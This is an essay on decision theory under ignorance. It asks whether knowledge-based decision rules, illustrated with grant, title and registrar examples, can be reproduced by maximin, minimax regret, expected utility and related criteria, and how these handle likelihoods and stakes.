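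Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy seven axioms, there is exactly one probability function under which the agent maximises expected utility. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. On this view, choices under ignorance do not need their own criteria. The diner who claims to have no idea whether the chef can cook monkfish will still accept some bets about it and reject others, and if those choices are consistent, they determine a probability.

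This argument applies only to agents who accept the axioms. Under one of them, the *sure-thing principle*, worlds in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Maximin violates this principle. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) attributes the failures of minimax regret to the same general fact that agents who follow a set of reasonable axioms must act as though they maximise expected utility. But it also reports that other axioms, due to Stoye, single out minimax regret. The theorems show which axioms correspond to which criterion, but we still have to decide which axioms to accept.

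Savage's theorem also does not tell the agent which probabilities to have. Without any evidence, a registrar who is 99% confident that the person is widowed can satisfy the axioms as well as one who is 50% confident. We could add the condition that the labels of the worlds do not matter, which *Maximin Safety* (2015) describes as helping to distinguish criteria that don't use probabilities from those that do. The probabilities must then be equal, and the choice again depends on how we divide the worlds.

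The derived probabilities may also not be what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that an agent's preferences could satisfy the axioms yet have little connection with their beliefs and desires. Someone forced to choose between bets on a stranger's marital status will pick one, but might pick another the next day.

### What the utilities mean

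Marković and colleagues object that a utility function has no meaning without a decision criterion. For example, we cannot work out the college's policy on grants from its scores alone. Suppose the college knows only that Mike's marks are high or fair, and that, as before, a correct decision scores 2, a wrong one 0 and an interview 1. Under maximin, the college should interview him. But approval is correct in three of the four possible worlds, so if the worlds are given equal probability, approval averages 1.5 and the college should approve the grant.

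The first of two replies is that maximin and leximin only require utilities to rank the outcomes, and a ranking has a meaning of its own. Here it means that the college would rather interview a student unnecessarily than reject one who qualifies. Marković and colleagues' own definition of a utility function requires only a ranking, since it assigns ordinal numbers. The ranking does have to compare outcomes in different worlds, which can be difficult, but the college's staff can at least understand the question.

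The other reply is that representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's give the numbers a meaning. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then an outcome has utility 0.8 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and having an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. This is a testable fact about the agent's preferences. But it comes from choices under risk, and a criterion for ignorance may use the numbers in a way that those choices do not support. Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954, asking whether a drop in utility from 5 to 3 causes the same regret as a drop from 11 to 9.

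So the complaint holds for the college's scores if nobody has said what they stand for, but not for utilities in general.

### Where the knowledge enters

Marković and colleagues summarise the criteria that score each option separately in one formula. For a knowledge state E, the agent chooses the option d that maximises

agg { u(w, d) : w in E },

where u(w, d) is the utility of d in world w, and "agg" is the minimum for maximin, the average for equal probabilities, and so on. Minimax regret fits if we replace each utility with the regret and minimise the maximum. K does not appear in the formula, because the agent's knowledge enters only through E. With expected utility, knowledge also changes the probabilities. Ruling out a world gives it probability 0 and raises the others in proportion.

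In the worked table, learning something can change the agent's choice but not the utilities. If the agent learns that world 1 is not actual, B dominates the other options, and every criterion picks it. The equal-probability criterion picks B when all three worlds are possible, but it picks C if the agent learns only that world 2 is not actual, because C then averages 4.5 and the others average 4. Maximin picks B in the three knowledge states that exclude world 1, and A in the other four.

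## When a knowledge rule is the same as an optimisation

The five-row title table tests what a company knows about a customer, while maximin compares the worst outcomes of the options. With the scores below, both give the same title in all 15 knowledge states.

| Title | Single man | Married man | Single woman | Married woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ms | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mrs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
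| Lady | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An exact title scores 3 and a wrong one scores 0. "Lady" scores 2 for any woman, because it is correct but less specific, and "Customer" scores 1 for everybody. Maximin uses only the order of these scores, so the company just needs to agree that an exact title is better than "Lady", which is better than "Customer", which is better than a wrong title. The next table shows the worst score of each title.

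| What the company knows | Mr | Ms | Mrs | Lady | Customer | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is a man | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Mr |
| The customer is a single woman | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Ms |
| The customer is a married woman | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Mrs |
| The customer is a woman, but not whether she is married | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Lady |
| Not whether the customer is a man or a woman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Customer |

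Marković and colleagues score only Mr, Ms and Mrs, with 1 for a right title and 0 for a wrong one. If the gender is unknown, all three titles have a worst score of 0, so maximin does not favour any of them. Adding the two vaguer titles, with scores in between, breaks the tie.

Other criteria can reproduce the table too. In every world some title scores 3, so a title's regret is always 3 minus its score, and minimax regret agrees with maximin. Choosing the highest average score, with all worlds equally likely, gives different results. If the company has ruled out only the married woman, "Mr" averages 2 and beats "Customer". The result changes if we replace the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 125 and pick the title with the lowest average penalty. In the same state "Mr" now averages about 42 and "Customer" 25, so "Customer" wins. If each step down multiplies the penalty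 by more than the number of worlds, one bad outcome outweighs milder outcomes in all the other worlds together. Any maximin rule without ties is therefore also an expected-utility rule with steeper scores. Someone who sees only the company's letters cannot tell which criterion it uses, or whether it uses one at all.

### Rules that maximin can reproduce

Marković and colleagues raise the question of how epistemic decision functions correspond to optimisation, but leave it for other work. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) had already answered much of it for maximin in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*. They start from a *policy*, which assigns an action to every knowledge state, and ask when there is some set of scores for which maximin would give the same actions.

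Their main condition is that the policy is *closed under unions*. This means that if two knowledge states get the same decision, so does their union. Every maximin rule without ties satisfies it. Suppose that maximin picks option d in the states E and F, and let d′ be any other option. The worst outcome of d in the union is the lower of its worst outcomes in E and in F, and the same is true of d′. Since d has the better worst outcome in each state,

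min(worst of d in E, worst of d in F) > min(worst of d′ in E, worst of d′ in F),

so maximin picks d in the union as well. The proof also works if the rule always breaks ties in the same order.

Conversely, with only two options and finitely many worlds, maximin can reproduce any policy that is closed under unions. Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate this in an earlier paper, *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), with an agent that has to decide whether to wear a sweater when the weather may be cold, mild or hot. They list its decisions for all seven knowledge states. It wears the sweater if it knows that the weather is cold, or knows only that it is cold or mild, and otherwise goes without. Maximin reproduces these decisions if, for example, the right choice scores 3, a sweater in mild weather 2, no sweater in the cold 1, and a sweater in the heat 0.

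The scores come from the policy. Each world has a right option and a wrong one. If two worlds have different right options, the agent's decision when it cannot tell them apart shows which mistake it is keener to avoid. We can turn these comparisons into a ranking as long as they never form a cycle. Suppose that option a is right in worlds 1 and 2, and option b in worlds 3 and 4. The comparisons form a cycle if the agent picks a in {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and b in {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Closure under unions would then require both a and b in {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is impossible. Any longer cycle contains one of this kind.

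A policy assigns an option to every knowledge state, and maximin can reproduce few such policies. With two options and three worlds, it can reproduce 26 of the 128 possible policies. With two options and four worlds, it can reproduce 150 of 32,768.

Closure under unions can also lead to odd behaviour. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other chocolate. Suppose he would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was either Swiss or from one other country, whichever country that was. If his policy is closed under unions, he must also eat a bar that could be Swiss, German, French, American, Canadian or Israeli. Maximin produces the same behaviour if missing a Swiss bar is his worst outcome.

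An agent who treats the countries as equally likely need not behave like this. Suppose that eating the bar is 3 points better than leaving it if it is Swiss, and 2 points worse if it is not. If one other country is possible, eating is better by half a point on average. If two others are possible, eating is worse by a third of a point, so the agent leaves the bar. This policy has no maximin version, even though every maximin policy without ties has an expected-utility version.

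With three or more options, closure under unions is not enough. For this case, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent ranks all the options in every knowledge state, so we also know what it would do if its favourite became unavailable. They add a condition called *closure under chains*, which requires the agent's dislikes to form a consistent order. In their example, someone dislikes skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow, and jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain. This person must then dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. Suppose they would prefer walking if they knew it was warm and jogging if they knew it was snowing. If they don't know whether it will be warm or snowy, they must prefer walking. Closure under unions alone would allow them to prefer jogging, but no scores would produce that preference.

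### Regret and the saving in space

Minimax regret and maximin can produce exactly the same policies. If each option's score is its negative regret, maximin makes the same choices as minimax regret. Conversely, given any maximin scores, we can raise the best option's score in each world to the same high number without changing any decision. The change could help an option d only in a state where d's lowest score came in a world where d was the best option. Every other option scored even lower in that world, so d had already won. Since the best score is now the same in every world, regret is that number minus the score, and minimax regret makes the same choices as maximin.

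Brafman and Tennenholtz prove the same for the *competitive ratio*, which divides the best available score by the score achieved instead of subtracting. Computer scientists use this measure for algorithms that must act before seeing all their input. All three criteria can model the same agents, but with different scores.

Scores can also save space. A full list of decisions needs an entry for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 knowledge states, whereas maximin needs one score for each option in each of the n worlds. For the greeting problem, a few hundred scores replace a list of about 280 trillion entries. Larger problems still need too many scores, since 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million worlds. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore suggest calculating scores from features of the worlds, for example as a sum, but they know of no theorem that describes which policies have such scores.

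### The two grant rules

The layered grant rules are equivalent to maximin with the three levels of scores used before: 2 for a right approval or rejection, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 for any interview. If approval is right in every remaining world, its worst score is 2. If it is wrong in even one, its worst score is 0. The same goes for rejection, so if neither is certain to be right, maximin chooses the interview, which always scores 1. This gives the correct decision in all 63 knowledge states. The same method works for any rule that chooses a decision if it is right in every remaining world and otherwise uses a default.

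Minimax regret also follows the layered rules if an interview scores 2 instead of 1 for a student with fair marks and no minority status. With a score of 1, approval and an interview both have a largest regret of 1 when the college cannot tell such a student from one with high marks.

The published table, which tests each input separately, is different. It approves minority students with high marks and those with fair marks, but it interviews Mike, a minority student whose marks are "high or fair". Any scores that produce the two approvals must rank approval above an interview in both worlds. Approval then has the better worst outcome, the smaller maximum regret and, whatever the probabilities, the higher average. It also wins under Hurwicz's criterion, because its best and worst outcomes are both better. No scores over these worlds and options can therefore produce both the approvals and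 the interview.

The same holds for criteria that need no numbers. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 1999) studies rules that use only which of two options is better in each world and which sets of worlds are more likely. It shows that such a rule must prefer an option that is better in every world.

The greeting table makes the same mistake when it gives "Hello" to a customer for whom it is evening in both remaining worlds.

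The mistake in the grant table appears only when the college can record "high or fair" for marks, or a link between marks and minority status. If each field contains either an exact value or a blank, there are four possible entries for marks and three for minority status, and the published table and the layered rules agree on all 12 records. If Mike's marks field is blank, for example, his marks could be low as well as high or fair, so an interview is right.

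Scores can even represent a policy of never awarding money without exact marks on file, if each world also specifies whether the file contains them. Approval and rejection then score 0 in every world where the marks are missing, so maximin chooses an interview for Mike. The number of worlds doubles from six to 12, and the scores now depend partly on the college's own records. This resembles what Marković and colleagues dislike about decision theory, namely that the agent's knowledge gets hidden in the utility function.

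### Is the interview a natural thing to score?

Marković and colleagues argue that utilities cannot naturally represent the interview. The college interviews a student because it lacks information about them, and no entry in a table of scores expresses that reason.

No single score expresses the college's ignorance, because an interview scores 1 whether or not the college knows anything. The set of remaining worlds represents the ignorance instead, and it affects the decision by lowering the worst scores of approval and rejection. The scores are easy to explain to the staff: a right decision is better than an interview, and an interview is better than a mistake. They also give a reason for the interview that the rule omits, which is that the college wants to avoid mistakes.

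The objection is stronger if someone chooses the numbers only to reproduce the decisions. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) says, as Marković and colleagues do, that utilities have no meaning apart from a decision criterion. In one example, an option gives 1 in each of 100 worlds, and another gives 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. Maximin picks the first option, which looks foolish if the numbers are dollars. But if we inferred the numbers from an agent's choices by assuming that it uses maximin, then the agent really does prefer the first option, and there is nothing to criticise. Such numbers don't justify the choice either, because they only restate it.

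The scores for grants and titles are better than that, because the staff can check the order of the levels without looking at the decisions. They cannot check maximin itself as easily. A college willing to make a few mistakes to avoid many interviews can agree with the order of the levels and still reject the decisions.

So the claim about the interview is too strong. The layered rules, which follow Marković and colleagues' description of the college's policy, have a simple set of scores. Their published table, which departs from that description, does not have one.

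### Savage's sure-thing principle

The published table breaks Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which is much older than any of these notations. Savage introduced it with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and considers the result of the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy now, although he does not know who will win.

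Unlike the story, Savage's formal postulate is not about knowledge. It is the one in the previous section about worlds where two options have the same outcome, and writers now often call it the sure-thing principle too. Samet (2022) recounts in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree* that Savage thought a literal version of the story's principle would bring in "undefined technical terms referring to knowledge and possibility". Hintikka's book on the logic of knowledge did not appear until eight years later.

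Maximin violates the formal postulate but satisfies the version about knowledge. Suppose one option gives 1, 5 and 9 in three worlds and another gives 2, 2 and 9. Maximin ranks the second higher. If both options give 0 instead of 9 in the third world, they tie, even though both changed in the same way. In the story, the businessman makes the same choice in two knowledge states that share no worlds, and also in their union. This is closure under unions, restricted to disjoint states.

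Expected utility satisfies this version as well. An option's average over the union of two disjoint sets of worlds is a weighted average of its averages over each set, and the weights are the same for every option. An option that is best in both sets is therefore also best in their union. The argument does not work for overlapping sets, as the chocolate example showed.

Hurwicz's criterion fails even for separate states. Suppose the weight is one half and there are four worlds, in which option G gives 0, 5, 5 and 5 and option H gives 2, 2, 2 and 7. If only worlds 1 and 2 are possible, G scores 2.5 and H scores 2. If only worlds 3 and 4 are possible, G scores 5 and H scores 4.5. But if all four worlds are possible, G scores 2.5 and H scores 4.5, so the criterion ranks H above G, although it ranks G above H in each separate state.

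| Criterion | Does the same decision carry over to the union of two separate states? | And of two overlapping states? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz, weight one half | No | No |

A rule can therefore break the sure-thing principle and still be an optimisation. The published grant table fails a weaker test, because approval is best in every world that remains possible.

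### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge how probable each now considers some event, then they must consider it equally probable. Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bacharach's *Some extensions of a claim of Aumann in an axiomatic model of knowledge* (1985) uses the sure-thing principle to extend this result from probabilities to decisions in general.

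If two registrars follow the same rule but have different documents about the same person, Bacharach's theorem implies that it cannot be common knowledge between them that one would permit the marriage and the other would refuse it. Otherwise, some set M of worlds would divide completely into possible knowledge states of the first registrar, all leading to permission, and also into possible knowledge states of the second, all leading to refusal. By the sure-thing principle, the rule would then have to both permit and refuse the marriage in the knowledge state M, which is a contradiction.

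Moses and Nachum found a flaw in this reasoning in 1990. *Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush 2013) explains that M is not a knowledge state that either registrar could have. In the standard model, each agent's possible knowledge states are separate groups of worlds, so the union of two groups is never one of the groups. The theorem thus depends on what the registrars would do in a situation that the model excludes.

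Tarbush avoids the flaw by reading the principle as a statement about what an agent *would* do if they knew less, and adding worlds to the model where they do know less. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, offer another formulation that avoids it. Samet states the principle without unions: if Adam knows that Eve knows everything he knows, and he also knows her decision, then he should make the same decision. This assumes that they want the same thing, like two doctors treating one patient.

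The objection matters less for a rule that has to handle any record that might arrive, because the union of two knowledge states is then a record with less information, and the college may well receive one. But if the form allows only exact values and blanks, no one can record a minority student's marks as "high or fair", so the rule's decision for that state never has an effect.

### People who break the principle

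People often make choices like the one in Mike's case. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day. They could buy the holiday, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day. Some students read that they had passed, others that they had failed, and a third group that they would get their result on that extra day.

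| Version | Buy | Decline | Pay $5 to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew the result bought the holiday, whatever the result was. Most of those who did not know it paid to wait for the news, although the choices of the students who knew suggest it would have changed few decisions. The college that interviews Mike to find out whether his marks are high or fair is in a similar position.

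These percentages do not prove that any individual was inconsistent, because each student read only one version. If 54% would buy after passing and 57% after failing, we can be sure only that at least 11% would buy in both cases. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by asking the same students three times. They imagined that they had already played a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and decided whether to play it again. When told that they had won the first bet, 69% accepted the second, and 59% accepted when told that they had lost, but only 36% accepted when they did not know the result. About 40% of the students accepted after both a win and a loss, and 65% of these refused when the result was unknown.

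*Thinking through Uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The cooperation rate was 3% when players learned that the other had defected, 16% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know what the other had done.

Later studies support the finding that people will pay for news they may not need more strongly than the finding that not knowing the result of one bet puts them off a second. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) repeated the two-bet problem in several experiments and did not find the effect. Ziano and colleagues (2021) ran close replications of both the holiday and the bet problems with 890 online participants, and reproduced the holiday result but not the bet result.

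When rules are based on what the staff say they would do in each knowledge state, some of their answers may break the sure-thing principle. A table with knowledge conditions can record such answers faithfully, but maximin scores cannot. This makes the table better for describing what the staff do, but if the goal is a good rule, it is more useful to notice the conflict and ask the staff about it.

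### An expected utility that fits everything

Could a more flexible kind of optimisation reproduce even the published grant table? Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, show that it could. They keep the general form of expected utility but replace its parts. Beliefs need not be probabilities, and can be any *plausibility* values that never decrease when a set of worlds grows. Utilities need not be numbers either, and can be labels such as "good" and "better". Two operations, ⊗ and ⊕, replace multiplication and addition. The *generalised expected utility* of an option d is

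⊕ over each outcome x of d: (plausibility of the worlds where d leads to x) ⊗ (utility of x).

Maximin has this form, with plausibility 1 for every non-empty set of worlds, 1 ⊗ x equal to x, and ⊕ picking the smaller of two values. The "sum" is then the worst outcome.

Minimax regret takes more work. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* treats a set of worlds as more plausible if it contains a world with a higher best available score, and chooses ⊗ to correct each outcome for differences in that score between worlds. In the previous section, option C scored 2, 5 and 7 in three worlds where the best available scores were 4, 8 and 8. The corrected values are 6, 5 and 7. The smallest is 5, which is 8 minus C's largest regret of 3.

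Chu and Halpern's main theorem in Part I is that every preference relation between options has a generalised expected utility, even if the preferences are irrational or intransitive. To prove this, let the plausibility of a set of worlds be the set itself, and let the utility of an outcome be the outcome itself. Let ⊗ attach an outcome to a set of worlds, and let ⊕ collect the results into one list. The "expected utility" of leaving the umbrella at home is then the list "wet if it rains, dry if it does not", which describes the option. Finally, define one list as better than another whenever the agent prefers the option it describes.

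The same construction works for Mike. We list the outcomes of approval, rejection and an interview in each of the two remaining worlds, and rank the interview's list highest. The only restriction is that two options with the same outcome in every world must get the same rank. If someone prefers a red umbrella to a blue one, for example, the outcomes must include the colour.

Part II is about whether generalised expected utility can represent whole decision criteria, which turn any utilities and beliefs into preferences. It can do so exactly if the criterion ranks options with a certain utility by that utility, and treats options alike if they give the same utilities with the same plausibilities. *Choquet expected utility*, a criterion for beliefs that do not add up like probabilities, fails the second requirement. Suppose that an agent is certain that world 1 or world 2 is actual but has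 no belief in either one separately. One option gives 1, 2 and 3 in three worlds, and another gives 3, 2 and 1. Under both options, each utility on its own has a belief of 0, so the criterion would have to treat the options alike. The Choquet method instead values the first at 1 and the second at 2, because the second is certain to give at least 2. If we may recode the utilities and beliefs and keep only their order, generalised expected utility can represent this criterion too, and almost every other.

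### What remains of the argument from expressiveness

Marković and colleagues argue for their logic partly by showing that it can express every epistemic decision function, and so every function that results from optimisation. Chu and Halpern's theorem weakens this argument, because it shows that a form of optimisation, generalised expected utility, can also represent any preferences. The two proofs work in much the same way. The logic can use a separate rule for each knowledge state, and generalised expected utility can use a comparison defined separately for each pair of options. If each knowledge state gets its own comparison, nothing connects the decision about Mike to the decisions about students whose marks are known.

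Chu and Halpern anticipate the complaint that their framework is too general to guide anyone, and call its generality "a feature, not a bug". They want a common setting in which to study criteria by adding restrictions and seeing what each excludes. They show which restriction on the generalised version corresponds to each of Savage's postulates. They also think the framework could help people who design software agents for users who describe their tastes in words like "terrific" and "terrible". They point out that a representation is compact only if the operations and the comparison have short descriptions, which is often true of natural choices but not of all possible ones.

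A notation that cannot express some rules can also prevent mistakes. If the college wrote scores for its six kinds of student and used maximin, it could not interview Mike by accident, whatever scores it chose. With knowledge conditions it could, so it needs a separate check that whenever every world in a knowledge state would get the same decision on its own, the state gets that decision too. A program can run this check on all 63 states of the grant problem almost instantly, and it would flag three.

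## What is lost without likelihoods and stakes

K conditions and maximin both give every world in the knowledge state full weight, however unlikely. Suppose the registrar has a divorce decree that looks genuine, and one decree in a million is a forgery. A world in which the person is still married remains possible, so K[not married] is false and the registrar must refuse the marriage. The registrar would have to refuse for the same reason if half of all decrees were forgeries.

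### How much doubt is worth accepting

Suppose that an action gains 1 if it is safe and loses L if it is not, and that doing nothing gives 0. If the probability of safety is p, the expected utility of acting is

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Loss if unsafe (L) | Act if the probability of safety is above | Doubt at which acting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
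| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999,999 | 0.999999 | 1 in a million |

An agent who follows the rule "act only if K[safe]" never acts while any doubt remains. If acting gains 1 when safe and loses L = 9 when not, and the chance of danger is one in a million, someone who acts in a million such cases can expect to gain 999,999 and lose 9, while someone who follows the rule gets nothing. Under the opposite rule, "act unless K[not safe]", an agent acts even when the chance of safety is 1% and acting loses 8.9 on average. K offers only these two thresholds for the probability of safety, one at certainty and one just above zero.

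No rule that depends only on the set of remaining worlds can do better, because the set is {safe, unsafe} whether the doubt is tiny or large. Under maximin, the agent does nothing for any positive L. Minimax regret does respond to the stakes. Acting can cause a regret of L and doing nothing a regret of 1, so the agent acts if L is below 1. Under Hurwicz's criterion, with weight *a* on the best outcome, the agent acts when *a* is above L/(1 + L). This is the expected-utility threshold with *a* in place of the probability. But *a* measures the agent's optimism, which is the same for a genuine-looking decree as for an obvious fake.

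Someone writing K rules can also allow for the stakes in advance, by requiring K[safe] where mistakes are serious and only not-K[not safe] where they are minor. They cannot do the same for likelihoods, because these vary from case to case. The objection therefore matters most to an office that has good information about likelihoods, for example from checking thousands of decrees. An agent without such information loses nothing by leaving likelihoods out.

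### Counting more as known

In practice the registrar would just enter "divorced". K then tests what follows from the file, and the possibility of forgery never enters the knowledge state. This works as long as someone with good judgment decides which doubts to ignore.

A general policy for ignoring doubts is harder to state. If the office ignores every doubt below 5%, its policy suits only a loss of L = 19. With L = 9, the agent passes up good actions when the doubt is between 5% and 10%. With L = 999, the agent accepts doubts up to fifty times too large.

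A fixed cut-off also conflicts with the idea that knowledge is a set of worlds. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, there is one world for each possible winner, each with a probability of 0.01%. If we remove every world with a probability below 5%, none remain. If we instead say that the agent knows every statement with a probability above 95%, the agent knows of each ticket that it will lose, and knows that one of them will win. No world makes all of these statements true, so no non-empty set of worlds can represent what the agent knows.

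The cut-off could move with the stakes. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath propose that you know something only if taking it for granted would not change what you ought to prefer. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action* (2008), object that you could then know each of two things without knowing that both are true. In their example, an action leads to a £10 fine if one law is in force and another £10 fine if a second law is. You are 90% confident that each law is in force and 80% confident that both are.

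The example does not include a value for the action, but £19 produces the result. The expected fines are £18, so you should act. Taking just one law for granted raises them to £18.89, so you should still act. Taking both for granted raises them to £20, so you should not. You can therefore know of each law that it is in force without knowing that both are. This cannot happen with sets of worlds, because if each law is in force in every remaining world, both are.

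A moving cut-off also makes K redundant. To find out whether K[safe] is true, we would first have to compare the expected utilities of the options, and the comparison already gives the decision.

### Ranking worlds by plausibility

Another reply is to rank the worlds from most to least plausible without giving them probabilities. Fargier and Perny describe a family of methods, by Craig Boutilier, by Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl, and by Brafman and Tennenholtz, that compare options by their outcomes in the most plausible worlds. The registrar can then assume by default that a decree is genuine, unless there is evidence against it, and permit the marriage. These methods take some account of likelihoods but ignore how much is at stake, so the agent acts whenever safety is more plausible than danger, even if L is 999,999.

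A rule-writer could combine several levels, testing K over the most plausible worlds for a greeting and over all but the most far-fetched worlds for a marriage. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade build a similar idea into a decision criterion. Each world w has a degree of possibility π(w) between 0 and 1, and at least one world has degree 1. The value of an option d is

min over w of max(1 − π(w), u(w, d)).

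A world with degree of possibility 1 counts fully, as in maximin. A world w with a lower degree π(w) cannot reduce an option's value below 1 − π(w), however bad the outcome there.

Suppose safety has degree 1, acting has utility 1 if safe and 0 if not, and doing nothing has utility 0.4. Acting is then worth 1 − π(unsafe), so the agent acts if π(unsafe) is below 0.6. If the possible loss is so bad that doing nothing is almost as good as success by comparison, with utility 0.9, the agent acts only if π(unsafe) is below 0.1. The criterion's threshold thus depends on the stakes. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes the criterion as a milder and more realistic version of maximin.

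The formula still gives up a lot. It takes the minimum instead of a sum, so ten separate small dangers reduce the value of an option no more than one does. Giang and Shenoy also point out, in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility*, that an option whose best and worst outcomes are both fully possible is worth no more than one that is certain to give the worst. They find this indifference unreasonable, since the first option offers some hope. Their own method values an option with a pair of numbers, the possibility of the best outcome and the possibility of the worst, and so ranks the first option higher.

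### Comparing without a common scale

The agent in the example above had to compare 1 − π(unsafe) with 0.4, that is, how unlikely the danger is with how good it is to do nothing. Ranking states by likelihood and outcomes by value does not tell us how to compare a likelihood with a value.

Fargier and Perny give an example with two worlds, whose degrees of possibility are 1 and 0.5. One option gives the best of four outcomes in the more plausible world and the worst in the other. A second option gives the second-best and third-best outcomes, respectively. If the four utilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the options are worth 0.4 and 0.3, so the riskier one is preferred. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the options are worth 0.6 and 0.7, so the safer one is preferred. The preference changes even though both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order.

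The obvious method for an agent with only the two separate rankings is to prefer whichever option is more likely to turn out better. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) found in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* that this method can lead to circular preferences. Fargier and Perny give a small example with three equally likely worlds.

| Option | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
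|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 2 |

F is better than G in worlds 1 and 2, G is better than H in worlds 1 and 3, and H is better than F in worlds 2 and 3. Whichever option the agent picks, some other option has a two-thirds probability of being better. The same thing can happen in elections, with voters in place of worlds, when different majorities prefer F to G, G to H and H to F.

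The method also ignores how much better one option is than another. In an example by Dubois and colleagues, one option gains 8.9 on average and another loses 1.1, yet the method ranks the second higher because it does better in worlds with a total probability of 5/9. In the safety problem, the agent acts whenever safety is more likely than not, whatever L is.

Replacing probabilities with degrees of possibility removes the cycles, but the resulting methods are either indecisive or very risky. Fargier and Perny consider purely ordinal methods with transitive strict preferences, meaning that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. They prove that if there are at least three ranks of outcomes, a single set of worlds determines the agent's preferences. An option that is better in all of these worlds wins, regardless of what happens elsewhere. If each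 option is better in some of them, the agent has no preference. In the safety problem, if this set contains only the safe world, the agent acts for any L, and if it contains both worlds, the method gives no answer. Dubois and colleagues reach the same conclusion about such methods.

Logics that combine knowledge with preference have similar limits. In *An epistemic logic of preferences*, Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023) define "the agent prefers p to q" to mean that, among the worlds the agent cannot rule out, every world with p is better than every world with q. In their example, a shopper named Alex prefers apples to bananas at equal prices, but prefers bananas on sale to apples at the regular price. Before he knows any prices, he prefers neither. Once he learns that apples are on sale, he prefers apples, whatever bananas cost.

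In this logic, K can be defined through preference, because K[p] holds exactly when the agent prefers not-p to not-p. No world is better than itself, so this can hold only if no world with not-p remains. The logic describes exactly how preferences change as an agent learns, but a single unlikely world can block a preference. If acting might be unsafe, the agent does not prefer acting to doing nothing, however small the danger. It does not prefer doing nothing either, because acting might turn out well.

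### Probabilities in the rules

The remaining option is to put probabilities into the conditions. Lang and Zanuttini (2015), in *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs*, do this for plans whose branches test what the agent knows. A branch can test whether the probability of p is above 0.9, or whether one probability is greater than another. K[p] becomes the special case where p has probability 1, provided that every world in the knowledge state has some probability. Conditions can also contain sums and products, such as

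P(safe) − 9 × P(unsafe) > 0,

which is the expected-utility test for L = 9.

The main example has five doors. Two have tigers behind them, and one of the other three has a princess. The agent can listen at doors 1 to 4. A tiger roars half the time when the agent listens at its door, and otherwise there is silence. The program listens once at each of the four doors. Then it repeatedly listens at the door least likely to hide a tiger, and opens a door when the probability of a tiger behind it falls to 0.1 or less.

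In a sample run, the agent hears a roar at door 3 and nothing at doors 1, 2 and 4. The probability of a tiger is now 0.2 for each silent door and 0.4 for door 5. The agent listens at door 1 twice more and hears nothing, so the probability there drops to 0.11 and then to 0.06, and the agent opens that door.

An agent who opened a door only if K[no tiger behind it] would do much worse. Silence never proves that a door is safe, so the agent would have to hear two different tigers roar. But the agent cannot listen at door 5, so it would listen forever in the 40% of cases where there is a tiger behind that door. The published program, by contrast, can stop too early. If two tigers have roared, the probability of a tiger behind each of the other doors is 0, so the loop ends before the agent has opened any of them. One more instruction would fix this.

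Lang and Zanuttini prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some policies have short programs of this kind but no short representation that is also quick to execute. The programs can be slow to run in large problems because the computer has to work out the probabilities before each decision. Checking in advance whether a program achieves a given average reward over a limited number of steps is no harder in principle than it is for several simpler kinds of plan.

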